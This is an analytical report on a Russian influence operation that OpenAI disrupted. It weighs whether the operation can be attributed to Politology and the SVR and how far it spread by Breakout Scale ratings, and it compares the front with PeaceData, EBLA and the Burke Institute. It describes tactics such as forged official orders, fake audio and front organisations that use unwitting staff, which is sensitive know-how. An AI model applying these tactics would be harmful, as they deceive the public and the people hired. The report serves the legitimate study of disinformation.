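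The government did not publish the evidence behind its announcement. In April 2026, when openDemocracy and its partners reported on the articles placed in Argentina, the intelligence service said it had taken the matter to the courts and prosecutors in October 2025. openDemocracy's *Russia tried to discredit Milei in Argentina* reports no trace of such a complaint.

Milei also had something to gain from the story, because he could blame Russia for hostile coverage instead of answering it. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Investigation reveals Milei was targeted by Russia disinformation campaign*, he called the espionage "of an institutional gravity rarely seen in history". Many of the negative stories about his economic record could have been true even if Politology paid to spread them.

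### Invoices for ChatGPT and Claude

The investigation that seems closest to Dark Clark concerns Africa. On 7 July 2026, All Eyes on Wagner published *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African Republic*. All Eyes on Wagner had obtained two invoices, from April and May, for basic monthly subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, each costing a little over €20. The billing address was a building with tourist apartments in central Madrid.

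The researchers traced the two email addresses on the invoices to Artur Tevosyan, whom they identify as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. One invoice was in the name of David Denis, who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui, the capital, for three months until January 2026. Media outlets affiliated with Politology began a smear campaign against him in March. The researchers think Tevosyan may have used the name as a joke. If so, the choice supports their identification of Tevosyan, because few other people would have had a reason to use that name.

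After receiving the invoices, OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. It said the users had mainly translated and summarised press coverage of the Central African Republic and done open-source research. Anthropic said it was investigating.

The invoices show that at least one senior member of Politology used ChatGPT in the same spring as the Lima forgery. All Eyes on Wagner did not connect him to Dark Clark, and the tasks OpenAI described to it did not include writing reports about Latin America. Both groups used ChatGPT for translation, but this is weak evidence of a link because millions of other people do the same.

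By July, OpenAI had a set of accounts that it could tie to Politology, and it could have compared their login and payment records with those of the Dark Clark operators. A shared payment card or device would have been strong evidence of a common organisation, and OpenAI would probably have said so. In October it still did not attribute Dark Clark to Politology, so it presumably found no match. This is only weak evidence that the operators did not belong to Politology. Tevosyan worked on Africa and had his own cheap subscription, so colleagues responsible for Latin America may have had entirely separate accounts.

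### Whether the operators belonged to Politology

According to Lautman, OpenAI argues for a link to Politology partly because the operators claimed credit for the Cartier story and the anti-Milei graffiti, both of which others had already linked to Politology. It also cites the operators' repeated questions to ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner.

The simplest explanation for the claims of credit is that the operators worked for Politology and were reporting their own organisation's work. This explains the questions less well, because employees should not need to ask a chatbot about their employer, though they might have wanted to know what the press had found out about them after the leak. A question about whether journalists had identified a particular manager would suggest an insider, and one as basic as "What is Politology?" would suggest an outsider, but the press accounts do not quote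 the questions.

The operators may instead have been contractors. Politology already paid people outside the organisation to place articles and paint slogans. A contractor who had arranged the graffiti could truthfully claim credit for it, and might also research the client. Or the operators may have been former employees. Someone who left when Politology withdrew from Argentina and Bolivia could have taken local contacts and a list of past successes to a new employer.

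A rival would have reason to study Politology too. Several Russian organisations run influence operations abroad, including the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American and European sanctions. Each has an interest in looking more effective than the others. After the consortium's articles appeared, a rival could have claimed events in Argentina as its own work. The operators' record of false claims makes this a serious possibility.

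But the operators could have safely claimed false credit for the graffiti only if their superior did not know who was responsible for it. Someone at Politology, or an SVR officer who received its reports, might well have known. If the operators did claim false credit, they probably worked for another organisation, or for a part of Politology that knew little about the work in Argentina.

The date of the claims would help decide between these explanations. Adorni accused La Compañía in June 2025, and the consortium published its detailed findings on Argentina in April 2026. If the operators described Politology's role in the graffiti before then, they probably had inside information. If they did so afterwards, they could have read about it in the news. Neither Antoniuk nor Lautman gives the date.

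The similarities in targets and methods slightly strengthen the link to Politology, which had attacked Milei and Ukraine, hired local people and forged an official letter. Politology was also expanding in Latin America. The Rio Times reports that it trained more than 1,000 content creators in eight countries, including Cuba, Mexico, Colombia and Venezuela. But Milei was an obvious target for any Russian group, and the reports to a superior are not distinctive either. All Eyes on Wagner notes that in February 2026 OpenAI described another user, who produced content for several African countries and whose prompts included Russian comments that seemed to come from a superior.

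Some connection with Politology therefore seems more likely than not, and membership is the most plausible form. But two claims of responsibility by people known to make false ones are not enough to state membership as fact.

### Whether the SVR directed them

The case that the SVR directed the operation depends mostly on whether the operators belonged to Politology, which the SVR probably supervised. If they did not, the evidence of the takeover does not apply to them. As an illustration, if there is a 60% chance that the operators belonged to Politology and a 90% chance that the SVR controlled it in 2026, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The SVR could also have directed a different group, which would raise the figure somewhat, but no published evidence points to one.

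Supervising Politology also does not mean directing each of its operations. Faddeev reportedly sets broad priorities, and a general could decide that Politology should weaken support for Ukraine without knowing that anyone had forged an order to schools in Lima. The unidentified superior who read the internal reports may have been a manager at Politology who had never met an SVR officer.

### Evidence that would settle it

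SRC's payroll is the most promising place to look. A salary payment traced to Intertechtrade, Inter or a person named in the leaked expense records would connect SRC directly to Politology. A payment from an unrelated company would suggest a contractor or another organisation.

The consortium could also search its files for SRC or Mia Clark. None of the three February articles by Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado mentions either name, but the reporters had no reason to look for them before October. A mention in the files would be close to proof, but finding nothing would mean less because the operators may have set up SRC after the period covered by the main leak.

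OpenAI may already hold other useful evidence. The operators might have typed a colleague's name, uploaded a document with Politology's project codes, or told ChatGPT who would read a report. The journalists or a government could check any of these against the staff biographies and plans in the leak if OpenAI shared more of its records with them.

### Russian responses

The October accounts by Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny and Lautman include no Russian government response to the Dark Clark report. The SVR and the people named in the leak did not answer Forbidden Stories' questions. The man accused in Argentina made his denial months before OpenAI described Dark Clark, and it concerned La Compañía.

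Intelligence services normally stay silent, so silence is not an admission. A denial would not have settled much either. Russian officials denied for years that the state was involved with Wagner, until President Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the state had fully financed it.

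## How far the operation reached

OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first time it had given such a high rating to an operation it disrupted. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before joining OpenAI. By June 2026 he was a principal investigator there, according to CyberScoop, so the company now rates these operations on a scale that one of its own staff designed. The definitions are public, though, so anyone can apply them to the same facts.

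### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find an influence operation seldom know what the operators hoped to achieve, so it is hard to tell whether they succeeded. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Nimmo proposed measuring how far the material spread, which is easier to observe. The scale's lower categories depend on how many platforms the material appeared on and how many communities it reached. A community might be the supporters of one party or the fans of one singer.

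A Category 1 operation stays in one community on one platform. A Category 2 operation either spreads to several platforms within one community or reaches several communities on one platform. A Category 3 operation reaches several communities on several platforms. In Category 4, the operation spreads beyond social media, and mainstream news outlets amplify it. In Category 5, high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it. A Category 6 operation triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

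The top category therefore mixes reach with danger. An operation with a dozen followers would qualify if it called for violence, even if nobody else saw the call.

### How the Peruvian forgery reached Category 5

The rating seems to depend on a single episode, the forged order telling schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine and Stepan Bandera. Huo reports that OpenAI considered this campaign, which was described in the operators' internal reports, the widest-reaching it had come across because a political figure responded publicly.

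The forgers sent the order by email, which the scale was not designed for. Only the schools that received it could read it, so the closest match at that stage is Category 1. It could have moved through Categories 2 and 3 if schools had posted photographs of the order on several social networks and different groups had shared them. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, and it was not necessary, because the story went straight to the press.

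According to Huo, the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place at a school. That report moved the story to Category 4. It is the best published evidence that any school obeyed the order, since it does not come from the operators' internal reports. But the operators claimed to have arranged press coverage, and if they gave Extra the photographs or the tip, the article is less independent than it looks. A reporter's interview with the head teacher would settle whether the school obeyed the order.

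The story then spread to Poland. The article that Huo links to appeared on 2 July in *Myśl Polska*, a small nationalist periodical that critics accuse of sympathising with Moscow. The education authority in Lima did not disown the order until 15 days later, so Polish readers had no official denial at the time. In response to the report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera, which took the operation from Category 4 to Category 5.

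The rating is reasonable by Nimmo's definitions, but it makes the operation sound bigger than this episode suggests. *Myśl Polska* is hardly a mainstream outlet, so the case for Category 4 depends mostly on Extra and on any other newspapers OpenAI found. The politician belonged to a part of Polish politics where hostility to Bandera is routine. The scale puts an operation in the same category whether one such politician mentions its claims once or a presidential candidate repeats them at every rally.

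### Whether it reached Category 6

If Extra's report is accurate, teachers put up Bandera's portrait because a forger told them to. That is a concrete action, which on a literal reading would put the operation in Category 6.

The argument against Category 6 is that the school event was part of making the propaganda. The operators needed photographs of Peruvian children learning about Bandera, and they got them by deceiving teachers instead of hiring actors. If any action that operators arrange were enough, an operation could reach Category 6, the top of the scale, by paying a man to paint a slogan on a wall, even if nobody had read it yet. The category makes more sense if it covers what people do after the material has reached them, such as cancelling a contract or attacking an embassy. But Nimmo's summary does not make this distinction, and the teachers, unlike a hired painter, did not know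 they were taking part in an operation.

The warnings from Peru's education authorities were government actions, but they were meant to stop the deception. Counting them would raise an operation's score because officials had caught it, and a ministry could lower the score by keeping quiet.

An entry ban like the one the Polish politician suggested would be a much clearer case, because it would be a policy that followed from the false story and pleased the operators. But Huo reports only the suggestion. OpenAI's choice of Category 5 implies that it did not count the school events or the warnings, which seems the better reading of the scale.

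### Fact-checks and denials elsewhere

Besides the Peruvian case, Johnson describes several others that drew a public response and that OpenAI connected with the operation. In March, two months before the Lima forgery, the Ecuadorian fact-checkers at Lupa examined the TikTok video claiming that the government was using shell companies to find recruits for Ukraine. The operators also spread fake audio clips of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

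In Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording during anti-government protests in May. The speaker, supposedly an employee of the state water company, said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The recording is much better evidence of activity in Bolivia than the operators' claim about the banking rumour, because the government issued a public denial that can be dated. It also shows that they were working against Rodrigo Paz's government, whatever they had thought of Luis Arce's.

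A denial shows that officials had noticed the recording and thought it could do harm, but not how many people had heard it, and Johnson gives no figures for listeners or views. Johnson writes that fact-checks and denials tend to come when a story has grown so big that the authorities have to respond. That may be true of ordinary political gossip, but a sensible official would deny a rumour about the water supply early, because the pressure can drop for everyone if even a few thousand people in a city fill their bathtubs on the same evening.

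None of these public responses comes from Argentina, so the collar story and the graffiti add little evidence that the operation reached far.

### The comparison of 30 operations

OpenAI concluded from the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed since early 2024 that those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts, Bot Mutiny reports. Few of the 30 rose above Category 1 or 2, according to Johnson. The ratings of individual campaigns in the table follow the same pattern. The table has two ratings for "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation that invented journalists, because OpenAI rated its articles and social media comments separately.

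| Campaign | Main channel | Category | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark Clark | Forgeries and stories in real media | 5 | A politician responded publicly |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Articles pitched to editors | 4 | Outlets published or syndicated almost 100 articles |
| Stop News, a Russian operation, as first rated in 2024 | Online content and apparent partner websites | 3 | The rating relied largely on partnerships that were probably fictional |
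| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media comments | 2 | The comments drew little engagement |
| Uncle Spam | Invented personas posting about American politics | 2 | OpenAI found little authentic engagement |
| Vague Focus, public side | Social media accounts posing as news outlets | 2 (low end) | OpenAI found little sign that real people shared the content |
| Tech and Tariffs | Posts and cartoons, mainly on X | 1 | OpenAI found little or no engagement with most posts |

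The pattern is partly built into the scale, because pickup by mainstream media defines Category 4. Suppose two false stories each reach 10,000 people, one through a newspaper and the other through TikTok. The newspaper story gets a 4, while the TikTok story gets at most a 2 unless it spreads to another platform or somebody prominent repeats it. The ratings would make newspapers look more effective, even though the audiences were the same size.

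The real cases come close to this. Stop News's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The Iranian articles earned a 4, although Johnson says they often drew few comments or reactions. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is its potential audience, not the number of people who read the articles. Another was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can post without an editor's approval. Views are also an imperfect measure, since someone who watches three seconds of a video may count as much as someone who finishes it. Still, it is far from clear that more people absorbed the articles than the videos.

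A second problem is that the sample includes only operations that used OpenAI's models and that its investigators caught. A rumour that spreads through private WhatsApp groups may reach half a city and never appear in the comparison. Failures are also easier to see on social media, where a post that nobody likes usually stays online for investigators to count. An article that every editor rejects leaves no public trace, so operators who tried and failed to get into newspapers may be missing from the figures or counted as users of fake accounts.

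Comparing campaigns within the same operation avoids some of these problems. Huo reports that OpenAI found that, among the campaigns the banned accounts mentioned, those aimed at established media appeared to reach a wider audience than those using fake accounts. The Iranian operators, who tried both methods, got a 4 for their articles and a 2 for their comments. Their skill and resources were presumably similar for both, so the difference is more likely to come from the method. But OpenAI still measured success largely by pickup.

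The general conclusion is still probably right. A newspaper already has readers with some reason to trust it, which a new fake account lacks. But the 30 ratings can't show how large that advantage is, or whether it would survive a count of actual readers. A platform deciding how much effort to spend on fake accounts should not treat the comparison as proof that they are harmless.

### What the scale misses

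*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, also questions how well the scale suits operations that don't need a large audience. It accepts the scale for operations that try to go viral, but proposes a new framework for a wider range, including those that work through individual conversations or by joining a community. It cites an April 2025 case in which Anthropic found a company-like operation using Claude to run fake personas for clients. Anthropic said such cases called for measures of relationship building as well as viral impact.

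SRC's articles about the Indian diaspora apparently drew little attention, so on its own it would probably have scored a 1 or 2 on the scale. Yet it gave the operators paid staff in the region, and its researchers interviewed experts, according to Huo. If the purpose was to build contacts or a reputation, the score would not reflect that until the operators used them. OpenAI had a similar problem with Vague Focus. It rated the public accounts but said it lacked the evidence to assess the "social engineering" (attempts to manipulate individuals).

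### Inflated results

OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for other people's work. This weakens the Category 5 rating less than it weakens most claims about Dark Clark, because Extra and the Polish politician responded in public, and the evidence of their responses doesn't depend on what the operators wrote. How much of the coverage the operators arranged remains uncertain.

The public evidence was weaker when OpenAI rated Stop News in October 2024. OpenAI placed that operation in Category 3 largely because it seemed to have set up partnerships with British websites. Later research by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and by open-source investigators showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. Operators can deceive investigators as well as their bosses, and a supposed partner's logo on a website is easier to fake than a politician's public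 statement.

The best-known evidence that Russian propagandists have inflated their results comes from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor whose internal files leaked to European journalists in 2024. Thomas Rid, a disinformation scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency misled its backers in Moscow about how well its campaigns worked, and that anxious Western coverage helped it do so. James Pamment and Darejan Tsurtsumia of Lund University likewise found in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) that the agency presented exposure in the West as a sign of success.

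The comparison is limited because outsiders could read the agency's files, whereas OpenAI has described the Dark Clark reports without publishing them in full. The agency was also a contractor with a budget to defend, which may not be true of the Dark Clark operators. But both had to persuade someone who could not easily check their work, and a superior in Moscow may know less about the results in Lima than Peruvian newspaper readers do.

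Researchers use fact-checks and denials to judge an operation's reach, but operators can also cite them as achievements in their next report. OpenAI's rating is especially useful to the operators here, who can now tell a superior that an American company considers theirs the furthest-reaching operation it has disrupted. Withholding the findings would be worse, because the unwitting employees and the schools would not learn who had deceived them. Publishers can reduce the benefit to the operators by identifying which claims were false, as OpenAI did.

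### Reach and persuasion

No published evidence shows that Dark Clark changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine or anyone's vote. The Breakout Scale cannot supply such evidence or show whether anyone who saw the material believed it. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to assess impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, which makes it practical for investigators who have a few days and a set of links.

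The responses in the Peruvian case also provide little evidence that the operation persuaded anyone. Teachers who held the event were deceived about who had sent the order, but that doesn't show they came to believe that Ukraine promotes extremism. The lesson presented Bandera as a hero, so it might even have improved their opinion of Ukraine. The Polish politician may have objected to Bandera's admirers for years, and no one has reported that the story changed anyone's mind.

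There is no sign that the operation affected elections. The fakes with known dates circulated from March 2026, after Argentina's midterms and Bolivia's presidential run-off in October 2025. The fakes may have made Paz's government less popular during the May protests, but Bolivians were already angry about fuel prices, and Johnson cites no poll that could separate the two causes.

Researchers were struggling with this question long before ChatGPT existed. Wanless wrote in *On Disinformation* (2020) that the effects of an influence operation are hard to measure even when there is evidence of the campaign. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), published three days before OpenAI's report, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but still treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

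One of the few direct tests examined Russia's campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once during the election campaign and compared their answers with the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and the study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This shows that posts can get millions of views without changing opinion, but the result may not carry over to a forged order or a newspaper story, which people have more reason to believe than a stranger's tweet.

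Independent experts have said little about the effects of Dark Clark. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher whom Huo interviewed, discussed the operators' methods and said that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught", but he did not estimate their influence. Lautman accepts that the operators exaggerated and reports OpenAI's rating without offering one of her own. So only OpenAI has judged this to be the furthest-reaching operation it has disrupted.

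A study of the Polish audience would be the most useful next step, because the story drew its most prominent response in Poland. Poland and Ukraine were already quarrelling over the UPA that summer, so a fall in Polish sympathy for Ukraine would not show that the Lima school story had caused it. Researchers would need to survey people who had seen the story and similar people who had not, which would be difficult because few respondents are likely to remember a single article from July.

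## How it compares with earlier fronts

Johnson reports that OpenAI called SRC "the most complex attempt to run a front identity that we've disrupted" in two and a half years. This compares SRC only with other operations OpenAI had caught, and it is a claim about running a front, not about influence operations in general. The headline of CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) drops that distinction by applying "most complex" to an "influence operation attempt".

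OpenAI had good reason to word the claim narrowly. In 2020, while working for the research company Graphika, its investigator Ben Nimmo co-wrote reports on two Russian fronts that had also used real people: a news site called PeaceData and a supposed human-rights group in Ghana. Both predate ChatGPT, so neither could be among the operations OpenAI has disrupted.

Most of the fronts OpenAI disrupted were much simpler. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking users who wrote messages posing as employees of three organisations focused on geopolitics. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that posted articles on several websites. Nothing published suggests that either had a staff of researchers. The closest comparison in OpenAI's records is the Burke Institute.

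### The International Burke Institute

The institute's website dates from February 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked archived copies and found nothing published before October of that year. The institute now lists hundreds of experts, according to *International Burke Institute*, Šlerka's (2026) investigation for the Czech outlet Investigace.cz. The list has included Noam Chomsky, Francis Fukuyama and at least two scholars who died before the institute existed.

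Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied. One of these, on migration governance, came from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, but the site published it under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the real authors is Kate Hooper, so whoever posted the article may have confused the two names. The site credited Hooper after OpenAI published its report.

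The institute itself produced the Burke Sovereignty Index, which it says measures the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries in seven areas, including "cognitive sovereignty". The United States comes first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. Fourth place is flattering to Russia but looks more believable than first place would. The accompanying country reports were less restrained. The one on France, for example, said the country "was opened like a safe" under President Macron.

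Most of the operation's social media posts got few views, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category 3. But Šlerka reports that the index and several of the institute's studies appeared in reputable media outlets and academic texts. If those outlets were mainstream news organisations, the operation may have belonged in Category 4. Academic citations could also outlast the website, since a student who finds the index in a journal has little reason to check who compiled it.

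### PeaceData

PeaceData claimed to be an independent global news organisation. According to *IRA Again*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, it published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic between February and August 2020, mostly for left-wing readers. Facebook linked it to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency (IRA), Prigozhin's "troll factory".

The site began by copying articles from other outlets, including 32 from Mint Press News, an American site critical of US foreign policy. Original English articles started to appear in mid-March 2020, and by August they made up most of the English output. Nimmo and colleagues think the copied articles were meant to make the site seem authentic and give it a political stance before it advertised for writers.

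It then recruited freelancers through Twitter and job sites. On the freelance marketplace Upwork, it advertised for at least ten "freelancers with the lowest rates" at a fixed $75 an article. The editors agreed on themes with each author. At least six of the supposed staff were invented people with AI-generated faces. One "associate editor", Alex Lacusta, tweeted only from Monday to Friday, within a shift of about eight hours, and promoted the articles in Facebook groups for socialists and disaffected Democrats.

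Few people read the earlier operation's articles. Its English Facebook page had 198 likes when Facebook removed it. The Arabic page had about 14,000, but many arrived in suspicious bursts. A post about energy exports got eight likes on 19 May, and a post with almost the same text got more than 9,600 the next day. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the operation's greatest success, if it had any, was persuading real authors to write for it.

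### The human-rights group in Ghana

Eliminating Barriers for the Liberation of Africa (EBLA) presented itself as a small human-rights organisation. It rented a walled compound near Accra, where 16 Ghanaians, mostly in their twenties, worked around a table, according to Africa Briefing's *CNN uncovers Russian US election trolls in Ghana*. EBLA gave them mobile phones instead of laptops and let some of them live rent-free in a nearby apartment.

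Their job was to run social media accounts aimed at Black Americans. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020), in *IRA in Ghana*, found that the accounts mixed posts about Black pride and beauty with others about racism and police violence. The accounts posted little original material and relied on a shared stock of memes, some of which the IRA had used in 2016 and 2017. A few posts were much more hostile, including one that called for a Kentucky state senator to be "taken out".

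The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia-funded troll farm targeting Americans runs out of Africa* reports that EBLA also expanded into Nigeria in late 2019 and advertised a job in Charleston, South Carolina, in January 2020. An employee there could have attended local meetings and met activists in person, which staff in Accra could not do.

Researchers at Clemson University, including Darren Linvill, noticed the suspicious accounts, and Facebook's investigators found them separately. CNN interviewed staff in Ghana. By then the Instagram accounts had between 235,000 and 265,000 followers (Nimmo and colleagues give both figures). A handful of posts, all uplifting rather than political, drew tens of thousands of likes and shares. The operators had not yet done much with this audience.

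### The four fronts compared

The table describes SRC itself where possible. Its last row also gives the rating for Dark Clark as a whole.

| | SRC (2026) | Burke Institute (2026) | PeaceData (2020) | EBLA, Ghana (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cover story | Research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America | Israeli "expert community" | Independent news organisation | Human-rights group |
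| Real staff | Paid researchers; number unpublished | Possibly a handful of representatives in Israel | Freelance writers | 16 people in Ghana, plus some in Nigeria |
| Who knew of the Russian control | Apparently none of the employees | Unclear for the representatives; the listed experts who answered reporters had no connection with it | Apparently none of the writers | Some staff, according to Facebook |
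| Content | Mostly original research | 34 of 36 sampled articles copied | Copied at first, later mostly original in English | Mostly borrowed memes and posts |
| Use of AI | ChatGPT for internal reports covering SRC's pay and staffing | ChatGPT for social media posts and comments | Generated faces for invented staff | None reported |
| How exposed | OpenAI read the operators' internal reports | OpenAI traced AI-generated posts to the website | The FBI tipped off Facebook | Academics, Facebook and CNN |
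| Reach | SRC's articles apparently drew little attention; Dark Clark rated Category 5 | Low Category 3 | English page: 198 likes | At least 235,000 Instagram followers |

### Whether SRC was the most complex

SRC was a more complex organisation than the Burke Institute. Its operators had to manage a staff and keep up the pretence that Mia Clark was real. The Burke operators had no known staff to manage, apart from the possible representatives in Israel. Someone could have copied the institute's 34 articles and added its list of famous names in a few days without speaking to anyone.

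The Burke Institute had the more elaborate public image, however, and was the more complex front if complexity is measured by what outsiders could see. It had a proprietary index, supposed experts around the world and accounts on several social networks. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing Meta, reported that the operation also tried to place invented papers by invented authors on genuine research platforms. SRC's public side, as far as anyone has described it, was a website with about 60 articles.

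The earlier fronts matched SRC in some respects and exceeded it in others. PeaceData published in two languages and put out more than ten times as many articles as OpenAI found from SRC. It also invented an editorial team, while SRC's operators are known to have invented one director. EBLA had an office, housing for some of its staff and a branch in a second country. In one way, its managers also had a harder job than SRC's, because they had to get Ghanaians to sound like Americans every day, while SRC's researchers could write as themselves.

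SRC stands out for combining a regular staff with original research. PeaceData bought its original articles one at a time, so it did not have to keep anyone employed. EBLA's regular staff mostly reposted other people's memes. SRC's operators were also running forgeries and fake recordings in several countries, apparently without involving the researchers. This made SRC harder to run than either of the 2020 fronts, though only slightly harder than EBLA.

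OpenAI's claim therefore holds for the operations it has disrupted, and it might hold for the four fronts together. But EBLA's managers did something similar in 2019 with phones and a rented compound.

### What real staff give an operation

Nimmo and colleagues noted in their PeaceData report that hiring real writers reduced the risk of language errors and gave the operators authentic people to hide behind. The Burke operation promoted a Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet, whose profile promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", a phrase PeaceData's freelancers would not have written. ChatGPT has since reduced the language advantage of hiring writers.

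Staff are still useful for work done in person, such as the interviews SRC's researchers did with experts. They also know which newspapers people trust and which subjects people would find offensive. A language model can give general answers about both, but it can't attend a community event or meet the organiser's friends.

Real people are also harder for investigators to recognise as part of an operation. Some of the accounts in the Ghanaian network belonged to employees and used their own names and photographs, so the usual search for stolen faces and invented biographies would not have caught them. Similarly, a suspicious reader who looked up an SRC author could have found a real person with a real career.

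The writers' sincerity also helps, because people who believe in an article will defend it and share it with friends. Several PeaceData writers posted their articles on their own social media accounts, which gave the site a little free publicity among friends who had reason to trust them.

### What they cost

PeaceData spent little on writers. Had it paid the advertised $75 for each of its first 500 English articles, including those it actually copied, the total would have been $37,500. Politology reportedly paid Argentine outlets far more per article, but that price included access to the outlets' existing readers, while PeaceData had almost no readers of its own. Regular staff like SRC's are a bigger commitment, because their salaries must be paid whether or not the month's research is useful.

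They also take time, because somebody has to discuss topics, read drafts, answer questions about pay and keep track of what the fictional manager has already said.

Unwitting employees are also difficult to steer. An operator who wants a particular lie in print can't explain why, and an honest researcher may refuse to write it or ask for evidence. PeaceData handled this by recruiting people whose opinions already suited it and choosing which articles to commission. Even so, only about 5% of its English articles were mainly about the American election or its candidates. SRC's researchers wrote about India, so getting them to write about Ukraine without arousing suspicion would have been even harder.

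Staff who don't know they work for a front won't try to hide it. Posts from the Ghanaian network discussed American news but carried location tags from Accra and its suburbs, which helped investigators locate the operation. A manager could have told everyone to switch the tags off, but that would have made honest staff wonder why they had to hide their location.

Above all, SRC's operators took the same risk as those behind earlier fronts, that anyone they hired could talk. Nimmo and colleagues warned that PeaceData had created "a pool of witnesses", and a worker from the Accra compound described its routines to CNN after the network agreed to disguise her identity.

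### What happened to the people deceived

The Ghanaian staff fared worst. On 6 February 2020, security services raided the compound. *I bless raids down in Africa* (2020), a blog post quoting CNN's report, gives one worker's account of being ordered to lie on the ground while officers pointed guns at them. The police questioned the staff and took the phones used to run the accounts. When CNN visited two weeks later, the compound looked abandoned. Twitter removed the accounts at the end of the month, and the manager in Russia told the employees to open new ones and continue working.

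Some people in the compound may not have been innocent. Culliford (2020), reporting for Reuters, quotes Facebook's finding that local people ran the network "some wittingly and some unwittingly". The worker who spoke to CNN said she had not known. An honest employee would find it hard to prove their innocence, because an outsider would have seen everyone sitting at the same table and posting the same memes, whether or not they knew.

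Some Ghanaians doubted the whole story. MyJoyOnline's opinion piece *Of CNN's Ghana troll story* called CNN's reporting sloppy and argued that none of the posts CNN cited gave reason to suspect that EBLA was a Russian troll operation. The writer had a point about the posts, since many real activists write about police brutality. But the stronger evidence was the links Facebook found to people associated with the IRA and the Ghanaian security services' conclusion that all of EBLA's money had secretly come from Russia.

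PeaceData's writers faced embarrassment, but they did not face armed police. Some had established portfolios, while for others this was their first paid writing. One had shared an article online as proof that they deserved a full-time job. Nimmo and colleagues withheld the writers' names, though anyone who had already seen the bylines could identify them. One freelancer, Jack Delaney, described in *The Guardian* how the site had recruited and used him.

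The academics on the Burke Institute's list had not worked for it. Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, learned of his supposed role only when Investigace.cz contacted him. The institute had also posted a downloadable article by Susan Ariel Aaronson, an international affairs professor at George Washington University. She told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute and found the situation "really disturbing". These academics could clear their names by saying they had never worked for the institute. SRC researchers did work for the center, so they have to persuade people that they did not know who was in charge, which is harder to show.

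Nimmo and colleagues also saw a danger to organisations uninvolved in the deception. After a case like EBLA, an official who dislikes a genuine human-rights group can more plausibly accuse it of being a foreign front. Real research centres in Latin America with foreign donors could now have the same problem.

### Checks that could have revealed the control

The Burke Institute would have failed almost any check. An editor could have searched online for a paragraph from one of its articles or emailed one of the listed experts. UNICEF, which the institute claimed as a partner, denied the connection. The site named no founder or leader, which is odd for an institute that supposedly brought together more than 100 experts from 50 countries to compile an index. Universities and think tanks could also search regularly for their employees' names, which would have alerted some of the listed experts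 much sooner.

There were conflicting signs of where PeaceData's staff were. The website described its editor-in-chief as an American living in the Czech Republic, an Upwork advertisement gave a German location, and people in Romania and Tunisia managed the Arabic Facebook page. Many small publications have scattered staff, so this proved nothing, but it was a good reason to ask which company would sign the contract. The editors' portraits had mismatched glasses frames and eyes in identical positions, which suggested they were AI-generated. Better image generators have since made those clues unreliable, but it is still worthwhile to look for evidence of an editor's earlier career outside the publication's own pages and profiles.

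A job-seeker at EBLA could have asked who paid for the compound and why a human-rights group in Ghana wanted its staff to post about American police. A real charity can usually name its donors, even if it keeps some confidential. But applicants who need the money may not want to keep asking, and free housing would make it harder to turn down the job over a vague answer.

SRC would have passed many of these tests. A search for copied text would probably have turned up little, and a journalist who phoned an author would have heard, truthfully, that they worked there and had done the research, which made the front more convincing. Someone had to look beyond the employees and check whether SRC was a registered organisation, whose name appeared on the salary payments, and where its director had worked before. An employee paid by an unfamiliar company could have asked how it was connected to SRC,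 though the payment alone would not have proved that SRC was a front, since many employers use payroll firms.

If the operators only wrote as Mia Clark, a video call might have exposed her. Video calls are a weaker test now than in 2020 because software can change a caller's face and voice in real time. Contacting one of her supposed former employers, using contact details found independently of SRC, would be safer, as would asking the other researchers whether any of them had met her.
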